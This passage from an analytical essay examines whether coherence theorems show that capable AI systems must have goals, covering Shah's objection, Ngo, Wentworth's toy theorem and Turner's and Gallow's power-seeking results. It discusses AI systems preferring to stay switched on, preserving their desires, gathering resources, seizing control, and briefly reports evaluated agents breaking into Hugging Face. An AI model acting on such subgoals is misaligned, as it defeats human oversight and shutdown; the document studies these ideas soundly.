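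Arbital lists several other loopholes. There might be something better than probability theory and expected utility that nobody has discovered. The process that produces an agent might reliably fail to remove one kind of inconsistency, provided that the agent also tolerates it. And some inconsistencies might do the agent no harm, so it would have no reason to spend even a little computing power removing them.

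The loophole for harmless inconsistencies is the most important because it allows preferential gaps that don't make the agent worse off. Omohundro's argument about self-improvement also allows such gaps. The advice to developers is therefore not to make safety depend on an advanced agent being coherent unless they have other safeguards. It might be possible, though difficult, to build an incoherent agent on purpose.

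### Wald's complete class theorem

The complete class theorem concerns an agent that doesn't know which of several possible worlds it is in. The agent chooses a strategy, which specifies what to do after each observation it might make. According to Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, every strategy that isn't dominated can be viewed as the strategy of an agent that starts by assigning a probability to each possible world (its prior) and updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule as observations come in.

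In the simplest version, there are n possible states of the world, and strategy s has utility uᵢ(s) in state i. The agent may also choose between strategies at random, with any odds it likes. If no available strategy does at least as well as s in every state and better in at least one, then there are probabilities p₁, …, pₙ for which s has the highest value of

p₁·u₁(s) + p₂·u₂(s) + … + pₙ·uₙ(s).

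Suppose there are two states and three acts. The first act yields 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, or (10, 0). The second yields (0, 10) and the third yields (4, 4). Neither of the first two acts dominates the third, since each does worse in one state. But an agent that flips a fair coin to choose between the first two gets an average of (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) in both states.

The third act is also never the best choice, whatever the prior. If p is the probability of state 1, the first act has an expected utility of 10p and the second has 10(1 − p). At least one of these is always 5 or more, and the third act is worth only 4.

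If the third act's payoffs are raised to (6, 6), no mix of the other two beats it, because any mix's average payoffs in the two states add up to 10, and matching the third act in both states would take at least 12. As the theorem requires, some priors now make the third act best. It is at least as good as the first act when 10p ≤ 6 and at least as good as the second when 10(1 − p) ≤ 6, so it is best for any p from 0.4 to 0.6.

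The same reasoning underlies Alice's trades, with fruits in place of states and relative values in place of probabilities. If an agent can mix or divide its options freely, and can't gain on one dimension without losing on another, then its choice is the best available under some set of weights. *Complete Class*, a 2018 post by Abram Demski, applies this kind of argument to groups of people, where it helps to justify utilitarianism. Demski considers the complete class theorem a more purely consequentialist foundation for decision theory than the usual ones.

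But the payoffs in the theorem are already utilities. Suppose they are thousands of dollars instead, and that the agent is cautious and values x thousand dollars at √x. A certain $4,000 is then worth 2, while a coin flip between $10,000 and nothing is worth about 1.58, so the mix no longer beats the third act. That act, which seemed indefensible, is now best for any p from about 0.37 to 0.63. We therefore can't tell whether the agent is wasting anything until we know its attitude to risk, which is what a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents.

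The probabilities also depend on how utilities compare across states. If we double every utility in state 1, the third act gives (12, 6) and the first gives (20, 0). The comparisons within each state stay the same, but the third act is now best for p from 0.25 to about 0.43. So we can infer an agent's probabilities from its choices only if we already know how much a unit of utility in one state is worth in the other.

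The theorem therefore doesn't support the conclusion Yudkowsky draws from it. It shows that an agent with a utility function must also act as if it had probabilities, or else follow a dominated strategy, but not that an agent must have a utility function in the first place. If an agent has a preferential gap between two outcomes, its preferences can't be represented by assigning each outcome a single utility, so the theorem doesn't apply.

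### Wentworth's review

The alignment researcher John Wentworth nominated *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* in LessWrong's annual review of older posts, calling it the standard reference on the subject, but with major gaps. He wrote that most people who object to coherence results know only the VNM theorem. He agreed with them that its assumptions are too strong, but said they don't know about the other theorems.

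In the review itself, Wentworth points out that Yudkowsky never mentions the VNM theorem, and doubts that it is a coherence theorem. He thinks the coherence theorems that matter are Wald's and a similar one by the statistician Leonard Savage. These derive an agent's probabilities from its choices, while the VNM theorem starts with lotteries whose probabilities are given. Wentworth summarizes Wald's and Savage's theorems as showing that a system either acts like an expected-utility maximizer under some model of the world or throws away resources.

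He is right that this is a real difference, and that an objection to taking probabilities for granted doesn't apply to Wald's theorem. But the critics' other objections still apply. Wald's theorem derives probabilities only because it takes utilities for granted. Savage's theorem derives both, but its first axiom is that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so anyone who rejects Completeness in the VNM theorem can reject it here too. Like the VNM theorem, Savage's is a representation result and doesn't involve wasted resources. Neither Wald's theorem nor Savage's supports Wentworth's summary on its own. His classification also differs from Yudkowsky's, since Arbital's *Coherence theorems* lists the VNM theorem.

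Wentworth more usefully points out that the examples have content because the agent wants more of a resource, such as money or apples, either for its own sake or for what it can buy. We can then say that the agent prefers X to Y if it spends resources to get from Y to X, and that it wastes resources if it could have reached the same result with fewer. He expects this to apply to living cells, which have to use energy efficiently. However, if an agent won't spend resources to move in either direction, this test alone doesn't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap.

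Yudkowsky raises several problems himself. An idealized financial market wastes nothing, but in general it doesn't behave like a single expected-utility maximizer. He attributes this to the theorems' assumption that a system has no relevant internal state. A bookmaker who receives private news may also change his odds for reasons outsiders can't see, again without wasting anything. The bets behind the rule for conditional probability fix a price before anyone knows whether an event Q will happen, and it isn't clear that an agent must adopt that price as its belief once Q has happened. Finally, the theorems assume that resources exist.

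Wentworth concludes that the best reason to believe in expected utility is that many different theorems point toward it, and that nobody has found the right theorem yet. Yudkowsky also relies on this convergence, which he compares to a set of spotlights shining on one structure. The four results that Arbital lists, however, cover different parts of that structure:

| Result | What it takes as given | What it derives | Penalty for violating its conditions |
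|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's complete class theorem | Utilities in each possible world | Probabilities and Bayesian updating | A dominated strategy |
| VNM theorem | Probabilities and the four axioms | Utilities | None |
| Cox's theorem | Beliefs that don't depend on the order of the evidence, plus other assumptions | Probabilities | None |
| Dutch book arguments | Willingness to bet at stated odds | Probabilities | A guaranteed loss |

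Three of the four theorems are about probabilities, and their agreement is good evidence that a capable agent's beliefs will behave like probabilities. Only the VNM theorem derives utilities, and it does not show that an agent is penalized for violating its axioms. The agreement among the theorems therefore gives the least support to the claim that an agent that avoids waste must have a utility function.

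## Shah's 2018 objection that any behavior maximizes some utility function

Even if someone finds the theorem that Wentworth thinks is missing and proves that every capable agent acts as an expected-utility maximizer, step 4 of the argument would still need a defense. That step goes from maximizing expected utility to having goals. In December 2018 Shah argued that coherence theorems can't defend it, because any behavior maximizes the expected value of some utility function. If he is right, learning that an AI system maximizes expected utility is no reason to expect it to have goals.

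Shah grants the earlier steps for the sake of argument. He objects only to the claim that intelligence alone implies goals, not to the separate claim that people are especially likely to build AI systems with goals.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

An agent's policy is a rule that specifies its next action after every possible history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. For any policy, Shah defines the utility function

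U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a robot only twitches, although it could walk to a charger. Over three steps, its history contains zero, one and then two twitches, and its policy after each history is to twitch. Each action that follows the policy is worth 1 and any other action is worth 0, so the robot collects 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If it went to the charger at the second step, it would collect 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Every other alternative also includes at least one step worth 0, so twitching three times maximizes the robot's utility.

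As Grace notes, others had made this observation before. Shah points to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, in which Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) used a similar construction for a more hopeful purpose: to show that some reward function would lead an AI system to avoid a list of safety problems. Such a function could reward the system only when its history contains none of those problems. They add that this doesn't show that anyone could teach a system such a function with a reasonable amount of feedback.

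One of that paper's authors pointed out a flaw in Shah's formula. Suppose the robot's battery will die after three steps, but recharging at step 2 would keep it running through step 10. A robot that only twitches gets a utility of 3. A robot that recharges at step 2 and twitches at every other step gets 9, so the twitching policy no longer maximizes the function. Keeping utility at 0 after the first deviation fixes this. Shah agreed, explaining that he had been thinking of an agent that never stops running, for which either version works.

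*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) has a version for policies that depend only on the current state, which doesn't need this remedy. This version assigns a reward of 0 to any action the policy might take and −1 to any other, so the robot gains nothing by running for longer.

| Utility function | Twitch until the battery dies | Recharge at step 2, otherwise twitch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each action that fits the policy | 3 | 9 |
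| The same, but 0 forever after a deviation | 3 | 1 |
| 0 for actions that fit the policy, −1 for others | 0 | −1 |

The uncorrected function fits a different robot, one that tries to twitch as many times as possible. That robot would have a reason to protect its battery, and Shah agrees that a superintelligent version would be a threat. But the robot he has in mind could be a random number generator wired to some motors. It wouldn't try to prevent a breakdown, and if it broke down, we could choose a utility function that assigns 1 to breaking down at that moment.

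The description is even less informative if the robot acts randomly. If the robot might take any of its possible actions at any moment, the function in the last row of the table gives 0 to all of them, so the robot maximizes its utility whatever it does.

Shah's argument is compatible with the VNM theorem, which implies that an agent whose preferences violate one of the four axioms does not maximize expected utility. The theorem concerns preferences over a given set of lotteries, while Shah starts with behavior and chooses the outcomes to fit it. Because each history is longer than the last, an agent never faces the same choice twice, so its actions can't contradict each other. Even an agent with a preferential gap between Berkeley and San Francisco does something after every history. Its actions therefore maximize a function of Shah's kind, although no utility function over cities represents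 its preferences.

### Circular trades without a loss

The same construction shows that an agent caught in a money pump can still be maximizing utility. The pizza customer who traded in a circle seemed to have wasted his penny because we assumed that he cared only about money and slices. But suppose he assigns utility 1 to the history in which he makes exactly those trades, and 0 to every other history. Then his trades maximized his utility, and refusing the first offer would have been a mistake.

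Preferences over histories can be ordinary. A driver might want to spend Monday in San Francisco, Tuesday in Berkeley and Wednesday in Palo Alto. She drives the same loop as Omohundro's agent with circular preferences, but the loop satisfies her preferences.

Gustafsson's defense of money pumps depends on restricting which outcomes count as different. Shah argues that without such a restriction, everything counts as an "expected-utility maximizer". If utility were restricted to outcomes such as slices and pennies, the customer would again count as losing, but this would add an assumption about what he cares about.

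Shah later found essentially the same technical argument in *Rational preference*, an older article by the philosopher James Dreier. Suppose someone chooses X over Y on one occasion, Y over Z on another, and Z over X on a third. According to Dreier, this doesn't reveal circular preferences, because the Y on the first occasion may differ from the Y on the second in ways that matter to the person. His solution is to ask people whether they draw such distinctions. If the pizza customer answers that one mushroom slice is as good as another, whatever trades led to it, then his answer and his trades together show that he is inconsistent, which his trades alone could not show.

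### What the theorem leaves out

Coherence arguments show how an agent's preferences should fit together, but Shah points out that none of them shows that an agent must have preferences. The twitching robot has no preferences in the ordinary sense, so it is hard to see what exploiting it would mean. We could define a system's preferences as what it would choose after a long time to think, but then we would need a definition of choosing that applies to AI systems and not to thermostats or rocks. If we instead infer preferences from behavior, we can again find a utility function that fits any behavior.

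Shah argues that a twitching robot could in principle be intelligent, so the example can't be dismissed on the grounds that the robot is too stupid to matter. Some part of it might predict the future very accurately and compute how to bring about different outcomes, without influencing its movements. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about the people who build AI systems, and the argument he is criticizing was supposed to work without such facts.

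In a comment on the post, he imagines an AI system in a deterministic world that it can predict perfectly. Arguments for AI risk should still work there, since perfect prediction would hardly make the system less dangerous. But Independence and Continuity are about gambles, which this system never faces. If preferences are just choices, Transitivity is the only substantive axiom left. A system can satisfy Transitivity whether it ranks human survival first or last, and Shah finds it implausible that this axiom alone could imply a catastrophe.

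He suggests thinking of a utility function as a compact description of choices. With 10 outcomes there are 45 pairs, so we could describe a system's choices by listing which outcome it picks from each pair. If its choices are transitive, a ranking of the 10 outcomes is enough. Once we add lotteries there are infinitely many options, but if the system satisfies the VNM axioms, 10 numbers, one for each outcome, still describe all its choices. The theorem allows any numbers, but the danger depends mainly on which outcomes get the highest ones.

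Shah makes a similar point about the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to disaster. Suppose a function gives 1 to good histories and 0 to bad ones, except that it also gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the worst result is a sore toe. The fear makes more sense if the mistake concerns something general, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. But functions built from such general concepts already describe goals. Shah also observes that Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals, and so assumes what step 4 is supposed to establish.

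### When it helps to call something a maximizer

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's construction and extends it to every object. For example, a bottle cap perfectly maximizes the utility function that gives 1 to whatever the bottle cap causes and 0 to everything else. Fernandez thinks this construction misses the connection between utility and goals, which depends on whether describing something as a maximizer is useful.

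Describing a system as a utility maximizer can save effort. Someone with a chess program's source code could work out its next move by hand, but it is usually easier to ask what move they would make if they were trying to win. The description can also be shorter than the alternatives, though not for the twitching robot. A program could predict the robot's behavior by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that modeled the whole world, worked out the consequences of everything the robot could do, and selected the action with the highest utility would be longer and predict no better. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behavior treats it as a maximizer. The choice of programming language affects the lengths, but only by a limited amount.

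Shah's utility function fails this test badly. We can't even write it down until we know what the robot will do.

Fernandez expects systems that pass the test to seek computing power and avoid being turned off, because we would do the same if we had their goals. He adds an example in which a utility function is harmless as a description of the twitching robot but potentially dangerous as a planner's goal. Suppose the function describes one future in extreme detail without mentioning the robot's policy. The robot would bring about that future just by twitching. A person who set out to bring it about would need an accurate model of the world, a lot of computing power and protection from interruption.

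Shah replied that the proposal proves too much as an argument for AI risk. For many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it pursues some goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. One reply in the same discussion was that a good definition should also count a mouse as having goals, although mice aren't dangerous, and that the danger grows with a system's optimizing power. This answers the laptop example by conceding that goal-directedness alone doesn't make a system dangerous.

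Another commenter doubted that the test would help anyone evaluate a proposed AI design. To apply it, we would have to work out how the system behaves and compare that with the behavior of various maximizers. If we could do that, we could check directly whether the system would deceive us.

Fernandez also thinks that most systems more intelligent than we are will be best described as maximizers, but he leaves the argument for later. Shah considers the two posts compatible because Fernandez bases the worry on goal-directedness instead of utility maximization, as Shah wanted people to do.

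### Policies too complex to build

The author who corrected Shah's formula also suggested that much of the original argument could still hold because of physical limits. Most policies follow no pattern, so implementing one requires storing an action for every possible history. Suppose an agent makes one of two observations at each step. After 300 steps it could have seen any of 2³⁰⁰ sequences, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine could store an action for each one. Any agent that someone can build must therefore have a policy with a much shorter description, and agents with goals might be among the easiest to describe.

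Shah accepted the broader point but replied that the twitching robot would be easy to build. The limit rules out nearly all policies, but not the simplest aimless ones. To show that advanced AI will be goal-directed, the argument also needs the premise that a short policy can be generally intelligent only if it pursues a goal. The commenter said he would like to make that claim but didn't offer a proof.

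Shah also cited Yudkowsky's analogy that it would be hard to build an agent that behaves as if it understands mathematics except that it thinks 2 + 2 = 5. Shah agreed that an advanced system's beliefs would probably be consistent, but having consistent beliefs is different from having a goal.

Complexity can also support Shah's objection. He expects that an agent whose software stores a utility function and uses it to select actions would usually be goal-directed. A function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple, and simple utility functions seem especially likely to produce goal-directed behavior. But coherence arguments concern utility functions that fit an agent's choices, whether or not the agent contains one.

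### Testing for agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned a similar idea into a calculation. They describe a device by how it responds to inputs, and an agent by the function it optimizes. They start with equal probabilities for the two kinds of explanation and update on what the system does:

P(agent | behavior) = M₁ / (M₁ + M₂)

Here M₁ is the probability of the behavior if the system is an agent, averaged over the possible goals. M₂ is the probability of the same behavior if the system is a device, averaged over the possible rules for responding to inputs.

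They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device chooses its move based on its last move and the contents of the square in front of it, while an agent tries to reach one of the balloons. Both may make errors.

| Behavior of the triangle | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 0.00 |
| Follows the walls | 0.00 |
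| Moves at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 1.00 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 1.00 |

Running in circles favors the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. Random movement favors it by only about 12 to one, because neither explanation predicts random movement well. The calculation therefore distinguishes an aimless system from one with a goal, even though both maximize some utility function.

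The result depends on which explanations are available. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The device explanation fitted better if agents had to keep a single goal, but the agent explanation fitted much better if they could occasionally change goals.

The only possible goals in the experiment were also the four balloons. If running in circles had been a fifth, an agent with that goal would also have explained the circles. Orseau and colleagues warn that in a more general form of the method, where any device can be represented as an agent, everything may look like one. They suggest compensating by giving agents a lower prior weight, especially agents with complex goals. The method thus avoids Shah's problem by assuming that contrived goals are improbable, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from a coherence theorem.

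### Filan's review and what remains

Daniel Filan, a colleague of Shah's at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, reviewed the post for LessWrong's annual review. He worried about goal-directed AI himself, but he judged Shah's main argument correct. He thought it mattered because it limits which arguments validly support that worry. Shah said this was exactly the right way to describe the post.

The objection refutes the inference from "this system can be described as an expected-utility maximizer" to "this system has goals". It also refutes the claim that intelligence logically implies goals. If utility functions can cover whole histories, step 3 of the coherence argument is true of every machine. Steps 1 and 2 are then not needed to reach step 3, and step 4 can't follow from it. Anyone defending step 4 has to say what the system cares about or how it was built.

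Many arguments for AI risk add premises beyond coherence, and Shah's objection does not refute them. One critic of the post argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, would remove a preference for going in circles. That may well be true, but it relies on a premise about training. Shah himself thinks that people are likely to build goal-directed AI, and he does not deny that a system with long-term goals would have reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown.

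Another reviewer objected that Yudkowsky had claimed only that agents with goals must maximize expected utility, not that intelligent agents must have goals. Shah replied that readers came away with the stronger claim whether or not Yudkowsky intended it. Wentworth called it "wildly misleading" to say that all behavior maximizes expected utility, since in his view this is true only if we count resources and outcomes in a trivial way. Shah agreed that for a particular system, such as a bacterium searching for food, the resources that matter will often be obvious, and that we can then use coherence theorems to make real predictions. He was objecting to the abstract argument, which assumes only that the system is intelligent.

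Filan's only reservation was about the title. He regarded the claim that nobody would agree to give away unlimited money for nothing as a coherence argument, and he thought it did imply some degree of goal-directedness. Shah answered that no theorem forbids such a gift. He might believe that the recipient shares his aims and would spend the money better, or he might value the recipient's happiness. We can call the gift a mistake only if we assume something about what he wants.

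## What follows if the agent cares only about outcomes

Shah could describe any behavior as utility maximization because he let utility depend on whole histories, including the agent's own movements. Some critics reply that Yudkowsky never meant to allow this. They would define utility only over the states of the world that the agent's actions bring about, which would rule out explaining a robot's twitching by saying that it values twitching.

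Assuming that the agent cares only about outcomes makes step 3 of the coherence argument informative again, because many ways of behaving then maximize no utility function except one that ranks all outcomes equally. It also makes step 4 more plausible, since an agent that cares only about outcomes seems much like a goal-directed agent. But this is an extra assumption about the agent, and its defenders have to justify it.

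### States and trajectories

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked what such a restriction would have to look like. The VNM theorem concerns an agent's preferences over mutually exclusive outcomes at a single moment. To derive Yudkowsky's prediction about how an agent behaves over time from the theorem, someone has to decide what counts as an outcome.

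Ngo considers two answers. Outcomes might be states, which are snapshots of the universe at one instant. In that case each state s has a fixed value u(s), and the total value of being in it, V(s), also includes what it leads to:

V(s) = u(s) + the highest expected V(s′) that any available action offers,

where s′ is the next state. Alternatively, outcomes might be trajectories, which are complete courses of the universe from beginning to end.

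He tests both on an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the agent cares about states, this behavior makes no sense. It could have spent all three days in the city it values most, which would have been worth at least as much as a day in each, and kept its $150. If the agent cares about trajectories, Shah's objection applies, since the agent may want to travel in a circle.

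So the coherence argument needs the version with states. Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires an agent's utility function to be about states, and that many sensible goals aren't about states either. A writer might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment wouldn't be enough to tell whether she had succeeded, because the records of earlier readers might be lost or forged. Shah gave him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. Ngo thinks most people care about trajectories to some extent, since they care about things like duty and character as well as results.

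The book example shows that snapshots are too narrow, but it shouldn't reassure anyone worried about AI, because a machine with the writer's goal would have to plan for a thousand years and would have good reasons to protect itself and acquire printing presses. One participant in these debates has argued that coherence arguments still apply to goals spread over many future times. They start to fail when an agent cares more about its immediate actions than about anything those actions cause. The restriction should therefore be that the agent cares about what its actions cause, and not about the actions themselves.

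Ngo's other difficulty, which is harder to avoid, is that the traveler never returns to exactly the same state. She is slightly older and remembers the trip. If San Francisco with those memories is a different state from San Francisco without them, her circular trip is as easy to rationalize with a utility function over states as with one over trajectories. People normally ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we don't conclude that he wanted an ice cream together with the memory of refusing one. But no theorem rules out an agent that cares enormously about memories of that kind, or about the exact pattern of static on a television.

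One reply to Ngo proposes grouping trajectories by the properties that developers, training methods or other optimizing processes might select for. None of them is likely to select for one random sequence of robot twitches over another, so all the random sequences count as the same outcome, and no utility function can single out the one the robot followed. This makes coherence a real constraint again. Ngo answered that coherence arguments add little if we must start from facts about which goals to expect.

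He concludes that formal coherence is a poor predictor of real behavior, and prefers Shah's openly subjective notion of goal-directedness. He later added a note saying that he is no longer confident his two definitions are useful, but that he stands by the post's general argument. His observation that no theorem picks out states doesn't depend on those definitions.

### Wentworth's toy theorem

In August 2024, Wentworth published *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which assigns value only to the state of the world at a final time T. Time passes in steps until T. At each step the agent acts, and the current state and the action fully determine the next state. The agent's policy can depend on the time and the current state.

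If all final states have the same value, every policy is optimal, so Wentworth sets that case aside as trivial. He proves that some policies are not optimal for any other assignment of values, and identifies exactly which ones.

The proof works backward from the end. Each earlier state is worth as much as the best final state the agent can still reach from it, and an optimal policy always moves to the most valuable state available. Suppose the agent could finish in either X or Y from each of two states at the same time. If an optimal policy leads to X from one and to Y from the other, then X and Y must each be worth at least as much as the other, so they are worth the same. Wentworth calls this pattern of choices an inconsistent revealed preference.

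These equalities form chains. If X and Y are worth the same, and so are Y and Z, then X and Z are too. When the chains link all the final states, the policy is optimal only in the trivial case where every final state is worth the same. Otherwise, the linked states form separate groups. The policy's choices between groups never form a cycle, so we can rank the groups and assign values that make the policy optimal.

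Suppose an agent starts in one of Ngo's three cities and has two steps, at each of which it can stay or move to any other city for free. Let f, j and b be the values of finishing in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley.

An agent that always stays put finishes in San Francisco if it starts there, although it could have reached the other two cities. This is optimal only if f is at least as high as j and b. The same reasoning applies when the agent starts in San Jose or Berkeley, so j and b must also each be at least as high as the other two values. All three are therefore equal.

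| Policy | Final city when starting in San Francisco, San Jose, Berkeley | Values for which the policy is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay put | San Francisco, San Jose, Berkeley | Only f = j = b |
| Move on to the next city in the circle at each step | Berkeley, San Francisco, San Jose | Only f = j = b |
| Go anywhere at the first step and to Berkeley at the second | Berkeley, Berkeley, Berkeley | Any with b at least as high as f and j |
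| Stay in San Francisco or San Jose, but leave Berkeley for San Francisco | San Francisco, San Jose, San Francisco | Any with f = j and b no higher |

An agent that cares only about ending up in Berkeley could drive in circles for 999 of its 1,000 steps and still be optimal, provided it gets there on the last one. The driving would count as waste only if the final state included the agent's remaining money or fuel.

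### What the toy theorem needs

Wentworth says the result depends on giving no reward before the end. If earlier steps could be rewarded, any policy would be optimal under some choice of rewards, because each of its choices could be rewarded heavily enough to outweigh everything later. He had made a similar point in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), where coherence constrains an agent's estimates of value only if its utility is long-term. He compares coherence to the laws of an electric field. An engineer can produce any field by placing charges freely, but in empty space a field has to obey much stricter equations. Similarly, coherence restricts how an agent behaves at a distance from the things it directly cares about.

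Wentworth had complained that Shah's objection relies on a trivial notion of outcomes, and the theorem shows what he meant. He adds that Shah says he was using the objection to make a different point.

The theorem also involves no traders or bookmakers. Wentworth uses this to answer the complaint that nobody will really try to money-pump an AI system. His reply is that the system faces choices all the time just by acting in the world. That answers part of the complaint, but the theorem still depends on situations the agent may never face. An agent that starts in San Francisco and stays there has done nothing inconsistent, and its actual behavior is perfect for an agent that wants to be in San Francisco. The inconsistency appears only when we ask what it would have done had it started in San Jose or Berkeley.

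Shah has agreed that utility maximization is not an empty description if we specify how a system would act in such hypothetical situations. But he asked how anyone would use this in an abstract argument for AI risk.

Even with values restricted to the final state, an aimless policy can count as coherent under the theorem. Suppose the agent could also drive into San Francisco Bay, from which it could never return. An agent that always stays put never enters the bay from land, and if it starts in the bay, it has no alternative to staying there. The three cities must still have equal values, but the bay can have a lower one, so the policy is optimal for an agent that assigns 1 to every city and 0 to the bay. A robot that only twitched would also count as coherent, as long as there was some irreversible accident that its twitching never caused.

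Ngo's point about memories leads to a more general problem. If every state contains a complete record of how the agent reached it, two different situations can never lead to the same final state. No policy can then show an inconsistent preference, and every policy is optimal for some assignment of unequal values to final states. The theorem therefore rules out some policies only if state descriptions omit such records.

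Wentworth considers the lack of uncertainty the theorem's most important simplification. He says it is easy to let chance affect the next state, but the proof fails if the agent can't tell which state it is in. He would also like a theorem that derives the agent's probabilities along with its values. The current theorem gives only a ranking of final states. A policy that is optimal when Berkeley is worth 2 and San Francisco 1 is still optimal when Berkeley is worth 1,000. Because the agent never chooses between gambles, the theorem can't show that the agent weighs outcomes by their probabilities, so it doesn't establish that a capable agent must maximize expected utility.

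He claims that the result also holds for agents that are slightly suboptimal. For example, if an agent never loses more than 0.1 in value by staying put, no two of the three cities can differ in value by more than 0.1.

But the theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the final state. As a reader of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* pointed out, the theorem gives no reason to expect that of a superintelligent system.

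### Counting end states

An agent can care only about outcomes and still have no interest in power. For example, an agent that wants to be in Berkeley gains nothing from a larger car. To predict that an agent will gather resources, we need a reason to think resources would help it reach the outcomes it values.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner and colleagues found such a reason in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) by considering many possible reward functions and working out which actions are optimal for most of them. Suppose an agent comes to two doors. The left door leads to a single end state. The right door leads to a room with three buttons, each of which produces a different end state. If the utilities of the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is behind the right door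 three times in four.

If an agent's utilities over end states are random, and one choice leaves m end states open while another leaves n different ones, the first choice is best with probability m/(m + n). For example, if being switched off leads to one end state and staying on leaves 99 others open, the agent would prefer to stay on 99 times in 100. Turner accepts that some reward functions make twitching or doing nothing optimal, but argues that most do not.

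The restriction to outcomes is essential here too. Suppose the room behind the left door also has three buttons, but they do nothing. If the agent cares only about end states, the right door is still best three times in four. If it cares about histories, pressing each useless button counts as a different history, so there are three histories behind each door and the right door is best only half the time. An agent with random utilities over histories is therefore no more likely to prefer the room where its choices have effects.

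The count also depends on which end states we treat as distinct. If each useless button turned on a light of a different color, and the agent cared about colors, the odds would be even again. The three outcomes behind the right door might differ only in ways no real system would care about. Turner's result gives a definite number once someone has described the possible outcomes, but it doesn't determine which description fits an AI system.

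Turner and colleagues show that an agent with random goals should not always choose whatever gives it more power. They define POWER as roughly how well an agent can expect to do from a given state, averaged over possible reward functions. In one example, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with a POWER of 2/3, but going north is optimal only a third of the time, according to Turner (2022) in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*.

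Suppose a long road leads to three towns and a short road leads to only two of them. If the value of each town to a traveler is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of the three averages 3/4 and the best of the two averages 2/3, so the long road gives her more power. But it is also a detour, and if she would rather arrive sooner, she takes it only when her favorite town is the one the short road doesn't reach.

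Turner's main results are also limited to far-sighted agents that choose optimally. An agent that cares mostly about its next few moments may have no use for options that open up later.

An AI system's behavior also depends on how it represents the world. One commenter on Shah's post observed that chess programs have become far better than people without ever trying to shut down other programs on the same computer to free up memory. A program that searches only over chess moves would never find that option. Another commenter imagined how a chess program could cause other programs to shut down without having any information about them. If it used up all the memory, the operating system might close other programs, which would let it search further and win more games. Training could then reinforce the habit. In that scenario, the rewards for winning produce the resource-seeking, and the program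 needs no preferences about the wider world.

### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) also gives agents random desires, to test Bostrom's claim that instrumental convergence makes catastrophe the default result of creating superintelligent machines. He finds that rational agents with such desires are still biased toward certain kinds of choices, but not all of these biases match Bostrom's list of common subgoals.

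One of them is a bias toward choices that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin flip between C and D. If each outcome's utility is a random number between 0 and 1, the coin flip is best about 29% of the time, while A and B are each best about 35% of the time. The coin flip's expected utility is the average of two random numbers, which is less likely to be very high than a single random number, so it is less likely to beat both alternatives.

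It isn't obvious whether this bias makes an AI system more dangerous. An attempt to seize control of a country is a gamble, so the bias counts against it. But if the attempt succeeded, the system could leave less to chance from then on. Whether the bias favors the attempt overall depends on the odds of success and on what would happen without it.

Gallow also finds a bias toward preserving one's desires, as Omohundro argued and Bostrom later predicted. Suppose an agent will later choose between two outcomes, again with random utilities between 0 and 1. If it keeps its present desires, it will choose the better outcome, which has an average utility of 2/3. If someone first replaces its desires with unrelated ones, its choice will be random by its present standards, with an average utility of 1/2.

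Turner's and Gallow's results both undermine the idea that danger requires an unusual, malicious goal. They don't show how large the danger is, because a bias that appears when an agent's desires are random may disappear when people choose them. Turner has conceded that the reward functions people provide are not random draws, though he thinks we can still learn a good deal about the underlying pressures from his theorems. A company that trains a system to finish a task and then stop is deliberately looking for one of the unusual goals that favor being switched off, and we can't tell whether it will succeed by counting the possible goals.

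### Does training supply the missing premise?

In 2026, after AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, a critic revived the dispute in a comment under Shah's post. The critic argued that Shah's objection fails because it ignores how AI systems come about. In principle, a system could have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades like the pizza customer's. But reinforcement learning usually grades a system on later results, so strategies that run in circles get worse grades, and training removes them. According to the critic, evolution has done the same to animals, which mostly behave in daily life as if they had ranked desires.

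One reply split the argument for danger into two claims. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason not yet given. The second is that a competent enough agent that cares about outcomes will pursue the alarming subgoals that Omohundro and Bostrom described. Shah argued that the second claim is not enough by itself.

The reply's author accepts training as a legitimate way to fill the gap, and gives the example of the reinforcement learning that companies now use on tasks with checkable answers. He expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but doesn't think anyone has proved that they must. He also warns against filling the gap by defining "coherent" as "effective at bringing about future outcomes", because coherent agents would then be goal-directed only by definition.

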